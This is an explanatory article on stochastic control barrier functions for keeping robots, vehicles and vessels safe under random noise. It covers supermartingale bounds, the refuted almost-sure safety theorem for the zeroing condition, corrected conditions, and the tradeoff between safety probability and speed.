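# Stochastic control barrier functions: keeping moving agents safe with high probability, and the cost in speed

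## Barrier constraints, random noise and the meaning of a safety probability

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical function that engineers use to keep a robot, vehicle or other machine out of dangerous states. Its value measures how much room the machine has left before it reaches such a state, and limiting how fast that value may fall restricts the controls the machine may use at each moment. Engineers have applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping in cars, to quadrotors, to teams of mobile robots and to walking robots.

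A stochastic control barrier function does the same for a machine whose motion is partly random. Wind, rough ground, slipping feet and errors in the model of the machine all act as noise that the controller cannot predict. A correctly built constraint keeps the machine safe forever if there is no noise, but with noise it usually gives only a probability that the machine stays safe for some length of time. Raising that probability tends to slow the machine, by an amount that depends on the form of the constraint.

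### The safe set and the constraint

The state x of the machine is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that describe it at one moment. The designer picks a barrier function h that is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is all x with h(x) ≥ 0.

There is no universal method for choosing h, and the choice takes some care because a state can be safe now even though a later violation is unavoidable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small car on a race track. The car can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs more than a metre to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. At that speed, a car a few centimetres from the edge and heading straight at it is still on the track, but no control input can keep it there. The safe set must exclude such states, so it shrinks inward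 from the edge as the speed rises.

Suppose there is no noise, and write ḣ for the rate of change of h. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system starting in the safe set stays there exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary. The idea is that h would have to be falling as it passed through zero for the system to leave. The theorem requires h to have a nonzero slope at the boundary. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives a counterexample without this condition, in which a point moves at constant speed and the barrier function is the cube of its position. The cube is flat at zero, so ḣ is zero there, but the point still crosses the boundary.

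A controller that respects Nagumo's condition and nothing more has no reason to slow down until the last instant, when it must cancel the whole approach speed at once. The resulting control jumps and can chatter. Asking for ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere removes the jump but is far too strict, since h could then never fall at all, and a robot that had backed off to 3 m from a wall could never return to 2 m. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopt a condition between these extremes, whose simplest form is

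ḣ ≥ −k h.

The gain k is a positive number with units of "per second". The value of h can fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the boundary.

The constraint works because it makes the derivative of h·e^(kt), which is (ḣ + k h)·e^(kt), nonnegative. So h·e^(kt) never decreases, and h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt). If h(0) > 0, this lower bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so h stays positive. A barrier function is a *control* barrier function when every state in the safe set has at least one allowed control that satisfies the constraint.

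The general theory replaces k h with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain that whenever some controller can keep the system inside the safe set, h satisfies the condition for some such function, provided the set is closed and bounded and h has a nonzero slope on its boundary. The linear form is enough for most of what follows.

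### The safety filter

Most machines already have a controller that steers them toward a goal, and its author may have given no thought to the boundary. Call its output the desired control u_des. A safety filter takes u_des and changes it as little as possible. At each control cycle it solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k h(x).

Many machines have equations of motion of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the control u enters linearly. Then ḣ is also linear in u, so the controls that satisfy the constraint lie on one side of a plane. Finding the allowed control closest to u_des is then a quadratic program, which a computer solves in a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds. If u is otherwise unlimited, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter leaves u_des unchanged if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise moves it perpendicular to the plane until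 it reaches the plane.

The alternative is to let the desired control through until the machine reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switch to an emergency controller. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that switching is the least restrictive scheme in principle, but causes jerky motion when the main controller keeps driving toward the boundary. The quadratic program corrects earlier and more gently.

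### A robot and a wall

Take a robot that moves straight toward or away from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall in metres and u its commanded velocity, positive when it moves away. With noise its motion obeys

dh = u dt + σ dW,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and dW stands for a small random kick. Set σ to zero for the moment. Then ḣ = u, and the barrier constraint is

u ≥ −k h.

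The filter sets the robot's velocity to u = max(u_des, −k h), where u_des is the velocity the main controller commands, h is the distance to the wall, and negative velocities are toward the wall. At 2 m from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when k = 1 per second and 1 m/s when k = 0.5. If the main controller commands an approach at 1.5 m/s, the filter begins to slow the robot 1.5 m from the wall with k = 1 and 3 m from the wall with k = 0.5. Going from 2 m to 10 cm at the fastest permitted speed takes about 3 seconds with k = 1 and 6 seconds with k = 0.5.

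A larger k therefore allows more aggressive motion, up to the limits of the hardware. On the fastest permitted approach, the robot decelerates at k²h. When h = 2 m, that is 0.5 m/s² for k = 0.5, 2 m/s² for k = 1, and 18 m/s² for k = 3, which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can supply.

Safety depends on k only when there is noise. Without noise, every positive k keeps the robot off the wall, so a designer can choose any speed within the limits of the brakes.

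### Brownian motion and the drift of h

The standard model of continuous noise is Brownian motion, a random path W(t) that starts at zero. Its change over any time interval is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the interval's length, and changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent. With σ = 0.1 m per square-root second, the robot's displacement from noise alone has a standard deviation of 10 cm after one second and 20 cm after four.

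That square root matters most over short times. In a ten-thousandth of a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.2 mm, while the noise typically shifts it by 1 mm. Over short enough times, noise always moves the robot farther than its velocity does, and these are the times that matter near the boundary.

An equation such as the one for the wall robot, with an ordinary part in dt and a random part in dW, is a stochastic differential equation. The general version is

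dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW.

A noisy path has no derivative, so ḣ no longer exists. Its replacement is the drift of h: the average change in h over a very short time, divided by that time. Mathematicians call the operation that produces it the infinitesimal generator. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, give the formula, which for a one-dimensional state reads

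drift of h = h′(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ½ σ² h″(x).

The first term is ḣ as it was without noise. The second comes from the noise and depends on the curvature of h, its second derivative. Ordinary calculus discards such terms because the square of a small movement is negligible. Here a random movement over time dt has a size of about √dt, so its square is about dt, which is comparable to the ordinary motion. With several state variables, the second term becomes half the trace of σᵀ(∇²h)σ, where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives.

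For the wall robot, h is a linear function of position, so its curvature is zero and its drift is u. For a corridor with walls at −1 m and +1 m, let x be the position across the corridor, let u be the sideways velocity, and take h = 1 − x². The second derivative is −2, so the drift of h is −2xu − σ². With σ = 0.1, the noise lowers h by 0.01 per second on average, even when the robot is exactly in the middle, because every random step away from the middle is a step toward a wall.

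Replacing ḣ with the drift of h gives the zeroing condition, drift of h ≥ −k h. For the wall robot this is again u ≥ −k h, but the condition now constrains only the robot's average motion, and noise can push its actual path away from that average. If the robot starts at 2 m with k = 1 and σ = 0.1 and approaches as fast as the constraint permits, its average distance from the wall after 4 seconds is 3.7 cm, with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm. If we treat the wall as a line the robot can cross, the chance that it is on the wrong side at that moment is about 30 percent.

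The chance that it has touched the wall by then is twice as large, about 60 percent, because after a first touch the robot is equally likely to be on either side. The robot satisfied the constraint throughout this approach. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted a 2021 theorem, which several papers had relied on, that the zeroing condition gives safety with probability one.

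### Supermartingales and the inequality of Ville and Doob

When noise is Brownian, it is more useful to ask how probable an accident is than to plan for the worst possible disturbance. Worst-case planning works when the disturbance has a known maximum, but Brownian noise has none. Prajna points out that a worst-case analysis of such a system will nearly always classify it as unsafe, however unlikely an accident is.

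The main tool for answering this question comes from the theory of gambling. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its present value, like a gambler's money when every bet is fair or worse. Suppose the gambler starts with 10 coins, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching 100. If p is the probability of reaching 100, the gambler's expected final amount is at least 100p. It is also at most 10, because no bet is favourable. So p ≤ 10/100, or 10 percent, whatever the betting strategy.

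In general, for a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at V₀ and any level λ > 0,

probability that V ever reaches λ ≤ V₀/λ.

Textbooks name this result and its close relatives after Jean Ville and Joseph Doob. It is useful because it covers the whole path. A statement about each moment separately would miss excursions that begin and end between those moments, as the wall robot's 30 and 60 percent figures illustrate.

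To use the inequality for safety, one needs a quantity that is small where the robot starts, large at the boundary, and never rising on average. In the corridor x² is a natural candidate, since it equals 1 at either wall. For a robot that does nothing (u = 0) the drift of x² is +σ², so x² does rise on average, at 0.01 per second. A correction repairs this. Fix a horizon of T seconds and define

V(t) = x(t)² + σ²(T − t).

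The second part shrinks as fast as the first grows on average, so V is a nonnegative supermartingale up to time T. If the robot hits a wall before T, V is at least 1 at that moment. Therefore the exit probability, the chance of leaving the safe set at least once within the horizon, is at most V(0) = x(0)² + σ²T. If the robot starts in the middle and the horizon is 10 seconds, this bound is 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or 10 percent.

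Harold Kushner derived bounds of this kind in the 1960s while studying the stability of random systems, including in a 1967 book. Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas brought them to safety verification in 2004. They used a function, called a barrier certificate, that is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and is a supermartingale along the motion of the system. Its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set. For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for such a function by convex optimisation, and Prajna presents this as the first computational method to produce a verifiable bound. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) treats the noisy and noise-free cases in one scheme.

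The supermartingale condition over unlimited time is strict, and even x² in the idle corridor fails it. Later work lets the function rise on average and accepts a bound that grows with the horizon T. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) takes a finer version of this bound from Kushner. It requires the drift of a nonnegative function B to be at most −aB + b, where a and b are nonnegative constants. B may then rise where it is small, but if b is small enough, it must tend to fall where it is large. When a is positive and b is no larger than a, the exit probability is at most 1 − (1 − B₀)·e^(−bT), where B₀ is the starting value of B. When a is zero, the exit probability is at most B₀ + bT, the same bound as in the corridor.

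Control barrier functions (CBFs) developed alongside this work. A first definition from 2007 effectively required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Aaron Ames and co-workers introduced the modern condition in 2014, first for functions like 1/h that grow without limit near the boundary, and later for h itself. Barrier certificates are used to check existing controllers. CBFs turned the same kind of inequality into a constraint that a machine can enforce while it moves, and stochastic CBFs combine that constraint with Kushner's probabilities.

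### Start, horizon, probability

Saying that a robot is 99 percent safe has no definite meaning without specifying where the robot starts and how long the figure holds. Wang, Meng and colleagues define a safety guarantee as a triple (x, T, p), which holds if a system starting at x stays in the safe set throughout the interval from 0 to T with probability at least p. The noise-free guarantee is the special case in which p is 1 for every safe start and every T.

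The idle corridor robot shows how much each part matters. The proved figures below come from the bound x(0)² + σ²T with σ = 0.1, and the actual figures come from the exact formula for Brownian motion between two walls.

| Start | Horizon | Proved exit probability, at most | Actual exit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 s | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 m off the middle | 10 s | 35% | 11% |
| Middle | 60 s | 60% | 39% |
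| Middle | 100 s | 100% | 63% |

By 100 seconds the bound is useless, since every probability is at most 100 percent. A better controller cannot remove the need for a time horizon when a computer-controlled machine is subject to noise with no upper limit. At each step the controller picks a control before the noise arrives, and it can respond only at the next step. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, observe that such a system leaves any bounded set with probability one if it runs forever, because eventually a single disturbance is large enough to push it out.

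Suppose a perfect controller returns the corridor robot to the exact middle before every step, and each step adds a normally distributed kick with a standard deviation of 25 cm. The robot hits a wall when a kick exceeds 1 m, or four standard deviations, which happens about once in 16,000 steps. At 20 steps a second, the average wait is 13 minutes and the chance of lasting an hour is about 1 percent. No controller can do better, since the middle is the safest place. In general, if the probability of leaving the set in one step is at least q > 0 from anywhere in it, the chance of surviving K steps is at most (1 − q)^K, which goes to zero as K grows. Weaker noise makes q smaller and the wait longer, often enormously, but q stays above zero.

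In continuous time, an idealised controller can react instantly and with unlimited force. A condition on functions like 1/h then keeps the system safe with probability one, as So and colleagues prove, but the controls may have to grow without limit near the boundary. Real motors have limits and real controllers run in steps, so safety guarantees normally cover only a finite horizon.

### Loose bounds and cautious motion

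Researchers in this field often call a method "conservative" for either of two different faults. One is a loose bound, where the proved exit probability is far above the true one. This is a defect of the proof, and the robot may still be moving well. The other is cautious motion, where the robot moves more slowly, or stays farther from the boundary, than the permitted risk requires. Cosner and colleagues use the word both ways about a single simulation. They call their controller more conservative than a rival because it leaves the safe set less often, and they call their bound conservative because it lies well above the exit rate they counted in 500 runs.

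The first row of the table gives a loose bound of 10 percent, when the true probability is 0.3 percent. Steering makes the gap much wider. If the corridor robot heads for the middle at 1 m/s for every metre of offset, its position has a standard deviation of only about 7 cm. The walls are then 14 standard deviations away, and the true chance of touching one within 10 seconds is less than one in 10⁴⁰. With x² as the function B, the formula of Santoyo and colleagues still gives a bound of 9.5 percent. Steering harder does not lower this bound, because the strength of the steering enters only through a, which does not appear in the formula.

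Loose bounds make robots move more cautiously when a designer has to prove that a safety target is met. Suppose the specification allows an exit probability of 1 percent over 10 seconds. The idle robot already meets this easily, but a designer who relies on the x² bound cannot prove it. The designer would have to require walls more than 3 m from the middle instead of 1 m, or shorten the horizon to about one second. For the same reason, the designer of a moving robot would lower the gain k or widen the margin around every obstacle.

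Excess caution can also come from the choice of gain or constraint. Setting k = 0.5 out of habit doubles the wall robot's approach time even when the noise is negligible and the risk is known exactly. Better probability theory would not shorten that time, but a different gain or constraint could. If the bound is loose, the remedy is a better function B or a sharper inequality. Santoyo and colleagues find that higher-degree polynomials tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

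## Brownian motion and the failed claim of safety with probability one

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) gave two barrier constraints for systems driven by Brownian motion and stated that each guarantees safety with probability one. The control-theory journal *Automatica* published the paper in 2021. One of the constraints was the zeroing condition, and the theorem that it keeps a noisy system safe forever stood for more than two years.

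Clark's first constraint uses a function B that grows without limit at the boundary, such as 1/h. This reciprocal condition is

drift of B ≤ α₃(h),

where α₃ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. B may grow on average while the system is well inside the safe set, but the permitted growth shrinks to nothing at the boundary. Clark's other constraint is the zeroing condition with k = 1, drift of h ≥ −h. Both are linear in the control, so a safety filter can enforce either with a quadratic program.

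The reciprocal condition can require unlimited force from the motors near the boundary, whereas the zeroing condition only requires that h not fall on average there, which an ordinary motor can often achieve. So and colleagues attribute the zeroing condition's popularity to the fact that it appears to guarantee safety with probability one without requiring unlimited force, but the theorem behind that guarantee is false.

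### A particle with no control

The counterexample is an uncontrolled particle that moves only by Brownian motion, dx = dW. With h(x) = x, the safe set is x ≥ 0. The particle has no drift and h has no curvature, so the drift of h is zero. The zeroing condition then becomes 0 ≥ −h, which is true wherever h is positive. By Clark's theorem the particle should never become negative, but Brownian motion started at a positive value eventually does so with probability one.

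The time this takes is easy to work out. As with the wall robot, the chance that the particle has touched zero by time T is twice the chance that it is negative at T. If it starts at 1 and σ = 1, the probability that it stays positive throughout is

2Φ(1/√T) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 68 percent for T = 1, 25 percent for T = 10 and 8 percent for T = 100. It tends to zero as T grows, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero, where the theorem has it as one.

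An active controller can fail in the same way, as the wall robot did on its fastest permitted approach. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) examine the same kind of system when it starts on the boundary of the safe set. At every later moment, the system is as likely to be outside the set as inside it.

Clark's own simulation, of several agents avoiding one another, had appeared to confirm the theorem.

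### Crossing times that pile up

Clark's proof compares h with a simpler process U, which starts at a small level θ chosen to be no higher than the starting value of h. U stays constant while h is above θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same random kicks as h and also falls steadily at rate θ.

Clark argued that U can never get above h or above θ. When h is between zero and θ, the drift of h is at least −h and therefore at least −θ, so U falls at least as fast as h does. When h is above θ, U stays constant at θ or lower. If both claims held, U would be a supermartingale that loses at most θt on average in t seconds. By the inequality of Ville and Doob, a small enough θ would then make a large drop in U arbitrarily unlikely, and h would be safe because it never falls below U.

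The argument is an induction over the successive times when h drops below θ and rises back above it, and the comparison at the end of each stretch is the starting point for the next. This induction covers all times only if the crossing times tend to infinity. They do not for Brownian motion, because a Brownian path that has just reached θ crosses it infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short. The first drop, the next rise and every later crossing in Clark's list therefore all fall at the same instant, and the induction does not cover any time after it.

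The proof by So and colleagues uses the symmetry of the motion. At any short time τ after the path reaches θ, it is below θ with probability one half. The chance that it has dropped below θ by then is therefore at least one half, however small τ is, so the chance that it drops immediately is also at least one half. Blumenthal's zero-one law states that an event decided by the first instant of a Brownian path has probability zero or one. Since zero is ruled out, the path drops below θ immediately with probability one, and by the same reasoning it also rises above θ immediately.

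A random walk with small equal steps shows why the gap matters. U does not change when the walk steps down from θ, but it rises by one step when the walk returns to θ. So U gains one step on h each time the walk dips below θ and returns. Making the steps 100 times smaller makes these dips about 100 times more frequent, so the total error does not shrink to zero. In the limit it becomes, up to a constant factor, a quantity called the local time of the path at θ. This missing term can lift U above h, and then a bound on U no longer guarantees a bound on h.

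### Why the reciprocal guarantee survives

Clark's proof for the reciprocal condition used the same crossing times. So and colleagues could not repair that argument, but they proved the theorem another way, using Tanaka's formula, an identity that includes the local time explicitly. Their proof bounds B by the sum of its starting value, an allowance for local time, a steady growth term and a noise term.

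The finite allowance for local time is large enough with probability as close to one as desired. A finite error invalidates the argument for h, which only has to fall a finite distance, but not the argument for B, which would have to grow to infinity.

There is a shorter argument when h has a largest value M. The drift of B is then at most the constant c = α₃(M). By the same reasoning that gave the bound B₀ + bT in the corridor, the probability that B reaches a level K within T seconds is at most

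(B₀ + cT)/K.

For the agent to reach the boundary, B must pass every level K. The bound shrinks to zero as K grows, so the probability of reaching the boundary within T seconds is zero. This holds for every T, which gives safety for all time.

### The corrected condition

So and colleagues used the reciprocal theorem to find a condition on h that does give safety with probability one. Write ν for the noise of h, which is the slope of h multiplied by σ. For the wall robot, ν = σ. Take B = 1/h, whose first derivative with respect to h is −1/h² and whose second derivative is 2/h³. The formula for the drift under noise gives

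drift of B = −(drift of h)/h² + ν²/h³.

The reciprocal condition requires this to be at most α₃(h). Multiplying by h² and rearranging gives

drift of h ≥ ν²/h − h²·α₃(h).

The zeroing condition lacks the term ν²/h, which grows without limit as h goes to zero. For the wall robot with σ = 0.2 m per square-root second, ν² is 0.04, so the robot must retreat at about 0.4 m/s when it is 10 cm from the wall and at about 4 m/s when 1 cm away.

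Nishimura and Hoshino obtain a more permissive version by letting B grow exponentially. They require the drift of B to be at most γB, where γ is a positive constant. The probability that B reaches K within T seconds is then at most B₀·e^(γT)/K, which again goes to zero as K grows. With B = 1/h, their condition becomes

drift of h ≥ ν²/h − γh.

This is the zeroing condition with gain γ, plus the missing term. The table gives the lowest velocity each condition permits the wall robot when σ = 0.2. Negative velocities point toward the wall.

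| Distance from wall | Zeroing, k = 1 | So and colleagues, α₃(h) = h | Nishimura and Hoshino, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −2.00 m/s | −7.98 m/s | −1.98 m/s |
| 1 m | −1.00 m/s | −0.96 m/s | −0.96 m/s |
| 50 cm | −0.50 m/s | −0.05 m/s | −0.42 m/s |
| 20 cm | −0.20 m/s | +0.19 m/s | 0 |
| 10 cm | −0.10 m/s | +0.40 m/s | +0.30 m/s |
| 1 cm | −0.01 m/s | +4.00 m/s | +3.99 m/s |

Far from the wall, the noise barely affects the permitted speed. Close to it, guaranteeing safety with probability one requires the robot to retreat. With α₃(h) = h, the robot must start to retreat about 45 cm from the wall. Under Nishimura and Hoshino's condition, it must start at 20 cm, or σ/√γ in general.

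Suppose the main controller always pushes toward the wall, so that the robot moves exactly at the limit set by Nishimura and Hoshino's condition. Its distance from the wall then behaves like a Brownian particle's distance from the origin in three-dimensional space, with a spring pulling the particle toward the origin. The robot's average distance from the wall is 23 cm. From there it takes, on average, about 18 seconds to come within 1 cm, where it needs to retreat at 4 m/s, and about three minutes to come within 1 mm, where it needs to retreat at 40 m/s.

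No real robot can do that, and a computer-controlled one would fail sooner. If the controller updates 20 times a second, it commands 4 m/s when the robot is 1 cm from the wall and holds that command until the next update. The noise has about a 14 percent chance of carrying the robot into the wall before then.

### How fast the retreat must grow

It would be natural to conclude that the corrected condition works because the control is unlimited. So and colleagues show that this is not enough. What matters is how quickly the control grows as h goes to zero. They consider processes in which

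(drift of h)/ν² = c·h^(−p),

where c and p are positive constants. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not fade away, h reaches zero with positive probability, even though the retreat speed has no upper limit. If p is greater than 1, h never reaches zero. If p equals 1, h avoids zero exactly when c is at least ½. The retreat speed must therefore grow at least like ν²/(2h).

The power of h comes from comparing how quickly the noise and the retreat move the robot. Random displacement grows with the square root of time, so the noise typically needs about h²/ν² seconds to move the robot a distance h. To offset this, the retreat must cover a similar distance in the same time, which takes a speed of about ν²/h. A retreat speed that grows more slowly than this as h shrinks can be enough at moderate distances but is too low close to the wall.

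With ν = 1 and a retreat speed of 1/√h, a particle that starts at h = 1 has a 9 percent chance of ever reaching zero. If it starts at h = 0.01, it initially retreats at 10 units per second but still has a 94 percent chance of reaching zero.

The choice B = 1/h corresponds to c = 1 near the boundary, twice the minimum. A function that grows more slowly, such as B = ln(1 + 1/h), also satisfies Clark's definition and reduces the required retreat speed to about ν²/(2h). The wall robot would then need about 0.2 m/s at 10 cm and 2 m/s at 1 cm, half the speed required with B = 1/h, but the required speed still grows without limit as the robot nears the wall.

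In the borderline case, c = ½, h behaves like the distance between a fixed point and a Brownian particle moving on a plane. The particle never hits the point, but it keeps returning and eventually comes arbitrarily close to it. A lemma by So and colleagues wrongly states that the lowest value h ever approaches is positive with probability one, both in the borderline case and whenever p is greater than 1. The calculations in their appendix give zero for both. When p is greater than 1, the retreat is too weak at large distances to carry the particle away permanently, so it keeps returning.

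The guarantee of safety still holds because h never reaches zero. But a controller that runs indefinitely in these cases will eventually need more force than any given motor can supply. With p = 1 and c = 1, however, the particle eventually escapes, and the chance that it ever comes within a distance r of the boundary is r/h₀, where h₀ is its starting distance. A particle that starts 1 m from the boundary has a 1 percent chance of ever coming within 1 cm of it.

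Bounded control can guarantee safety with probability one if the noise fades at the boundary. In the standard model of a share price, for example, random changes are proportional to the price, so ν²/h goes to zero along with h, and the price never reaches zero. The wind acting on a drone, however, does not fade as the drone nears a wall. *On A Notion of Stochastic Zeroing Barrier Function* (Tamba, Hu and Nazaruddin, 2020) gives another zeroing condition for noisy systems, but Nishimura and Hoshino consider its requirements on the noise hard to meet.

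### Work that relied on the theorem

Five papers used the false guarantee, according to So and colleagues. Marcus Pereira and co-workers used it in 2021 for optimal control with neural networks, and Lin Song and co-workers in 2022 for networks of agents. In 2023 Matti Vahs and Jana Tumova used it in two papers, one on barrier functions with corners and one on robots whose state is uncertain. Clinton Enwerem and John Baras used it, also in 2023, for the collective control of agents with noisy inputs. The controllers in these papers may still perform well, but the theorem does not prove that they are safe with probability one.

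van Wijk (2023), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics*, put the citations at more than 50 and dated the refutation to 5 December 2023. Van Wijk had already switched to the corrected condition, for a firm that uses advertising to win customers but must keep its market share below a cap to avoid breaking monopoly rules.

Clark co-authored the refutation. *Automatica* published the correction in October 2025, in Clark's reply to a comment on the original paper. In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, Clark (2025) agreed that the zeroing theorem is incorrect and supplied a corrected proof of the reciprocal theorem.

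### A guarantee with limited force

Giving up certainty makes it possible to limit the force. Nishimura and Hoshino propose a condition for this purpose,

drift of h ≥ ½bν²,

where b is a positive constant. It makes e^(−bh) a supermartingale, because the drift of that function is

b·e^(−bh)·(½bν² − drift of h),

which the condition keeps at or below zero. The function starts at e^(−bh₀) and equals 1 at the boundary. By the inequality of Ville and Doob, the probability of ever reaching the boundary is at most e^(−bh₀), with no time limit.

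For the wall robot with σ = 0.2, the condition requires a retreat speed of at least 0.02b m/s. To hold the risk to 1 percent from a start at 1 m, b must be 4.6, so the robot must retreat at a steady 9 cm/s. From 10 cm, b must be 46 and the speed 92 cm/s. Ordinary motors can reach these speeds. A robot with top speed U can use any b up to 2U/σ².

But the robot must retreat however far it is from the wall, so it can never approach anything or even stay where it is. In a corridor, the condition is impossible to satisfy because at the exact middle, where h = 1 − x² is largest, the noise lowers h on average and no sideways velocity can raise it.

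Nishimura and Hoshino therefore also consider imposing the condition only in a band next to the boundary. The resulting guarantee, which they call transient safety, is much weaker. If the robot starts inside the band, the probability that it reaches the boundary before leaving the band on the safe side is at most e^(−bh₀). This bound covers only one visit to the band, and each later visit adds risk. A robot with a 1 percent chance of hitting the wall on each approach has a 63 percent chance of hitting it at least once in 100 independent approaches.

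*Stochastic Safety-critical Control Compensating Safety Probability for Marine Vessel Tracking* (Matsuo, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the band condition to a simulated vessel that follows a planned course through wind and waves. The state consists of two position errors and a heading error, and the safe set is an ellipsoid around zero error. The paper compares an ordinary tracking controller with two others that add a linear or a nonlinear correction to it. The nonlinear correction acts at full strength only near the edge of the safe set.

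| Controller | Stated probability of staying safe for all time, at least | Ten noisy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 0.43% | Paths left the safe set |
| With linear correction | 99.7% | All stayed inside |
| With nonlinear correction | 95.0% | All stayed inside |

Matsuo and colleagues write that the runs accurately reflect the calculated probabilities, but ten runs are too few to show that. A controller that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. A lower bound of 0.43 percent is also compatible with almost any result.

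The formula behind the 99.7 percent requires the matrix that describes the correction to be a multiple of the matrix that describes the noise. No choice of gains can achieve this, because the first matrix has rank two (the vessel has two independent controls) and the second has rank one (the model has a single source of noise).

The claim of safety for all time is even harder to defend. Matsuo and colleagues impose the condition only in the band, as in the earlier definition of transient safety, but their proof treats e^(−bh) as a supermartingale at all times after the vessel first enters the band, even when the vessel is back outside it. The noise in their model has the same strength everywhere, so under either linear controller, the chance of leaving the safe set within the next minute is at least some fixed positive number, wherever in the set the vessel is. Over unlimited time, the vessel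 in the linear model therefore leaves the set with probability one, as the corridor robot does.

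## Cruise control under three stochastic barrier conditions

The reciprocal condition gives safety with probability one but can demand unlimited force, while the zeroing condition needs only moderate force and gives no such certainty. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues propose something between the two, which is that h should never fall on average:

drift of h ≥ 0.

They use the name "stochastic control barrier function" only for a function h that allows this. They compare the nonnegative-drift condition with the other two in theory, and then with one of them at a time in simulations of a car and a robot.

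### A bound with no time limit

Let M be the largest value of h, h₀ its starting value, and V = M − h. V is never negative inside the safe set, and since h does not fall on average, V does not rise on average. V is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale until the agent leaves the set. It starts at M − h₀ and equals M at the boundary, so by the inequality of Ville and Doob the probability of ever reaching the boundary is at most (M − h₀)/M. In other words,

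probability of staying safe forever ≥ h₀/M.

Suppose the wall robot starts 2 m from the wall, and a dock 4 m from the wall stops it permanently if it gets there. Then M = 4 and the bound is 50 percent. The bound is exact if the robot moves only by noise, because it is then equally likely to reach the dock or the wall first.

The bound depends on the dock because the noise must vanish somewhere in a bounded set. At the peak of a smooth h, as in the middle of the corridor, noise can only lower h, and no control can prevent this. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) cites Kushner for the general result that no supermartingale of this kind exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. The bound can still apply on an unbounded set if h levels off without reaching a peak. For example, 1 − e^(−bh)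 levels off at 1 as the wall robot moves away from the wall. Requiring this function to have nonnegative drift gives Nishimura and Hoshino's steady-retreat condition and their bound of 1 − e^(−bh₀).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions with Bayesian Inference for Unknown Stochastic Differential Equations*, tested the h₀/M bound on a system whose safe set is a disc of radius 1, with M = 1. From a start with h = 0.5, 91 percent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe, above the bound of 50 percent. From h = 0.35, 55 percent did, above the bound of 35 percent. But the theorem does not apply to this system, because its nonnegative-drift condition fails at the centre of the disc. The noise has a constant strength of 0.2 in each direction, which lowers h there by 0.08 per second on average, whatever the control.

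Where the theorem does apply, a little extra control can greatly improve the bound. Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, notes that if some power Vⁿ also has no upward drift, the bound on the exit probability falls to its n-th power. For the robot with the dock, n = 4 lowers the bound from 50 percent to about 6 percent. With σ = 0.1, this takes a retreat speed of 0.015/V m/s, where V is here the distance to the dock. This speed is less than 1 cm/s at the start but grows as the robot nears the dock.

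### The zeroing bound and its exponent

Under the zeroing condition, drift of h ≥ −k h, the quantity h·e^(kt) does not fall on average before the agent leaves the safe set. Freeze this quantity at zero when the agent leaves. At time T it is at most M·e^(kT) in the runs that are still safe and zero in the others, and its average is at least h₀. Therefore

probability of staying safe for T seconds ≥ (h₀/M)·e^(−kT).

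Santoyo and colleagues restate a theorem of Kushner's that gives the same result when B = 1 − h/M and both of the theorem's constants equal k.

Wang and colleagues print e^(−cT) instead, where c is their symbol for M, and the 2023 paper repeats it. This must be a mistake. The decay rate in Kushner's bound is the constant term in the drift bound divided by the level at the boundary, which here is kc/c = k. The printed exponent also depends on the unit of length. For the wall with h₀ = 2 m, M = 4 m, k = 1 and T = 2 seconds, the correct lower bound on the probability of staying safe is about 7 percent, and the printed one is 0.02 percent. With the same distances in kilometres, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 48 percent over 10 seconds. But with σ = 0.1, a robot on its fastest permitted approach has a 0.1 percent chance of staying safe for that long.

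Setting k to zero turns the zeroing condition into the nonnegative-drift condition, and its bound into h₀/M. The table shows how much speed a designer gives up to improve the guarantee. The last column assumes σ = 0.1 and a robot that always approaches as fast as the condition allows.

| Gain k | Fastest approach at 2 m | Proved chance of 2 safe seconds, at least | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
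| 0 (nonnegative drift) | 0 m/s | 50% | nearly 100% |
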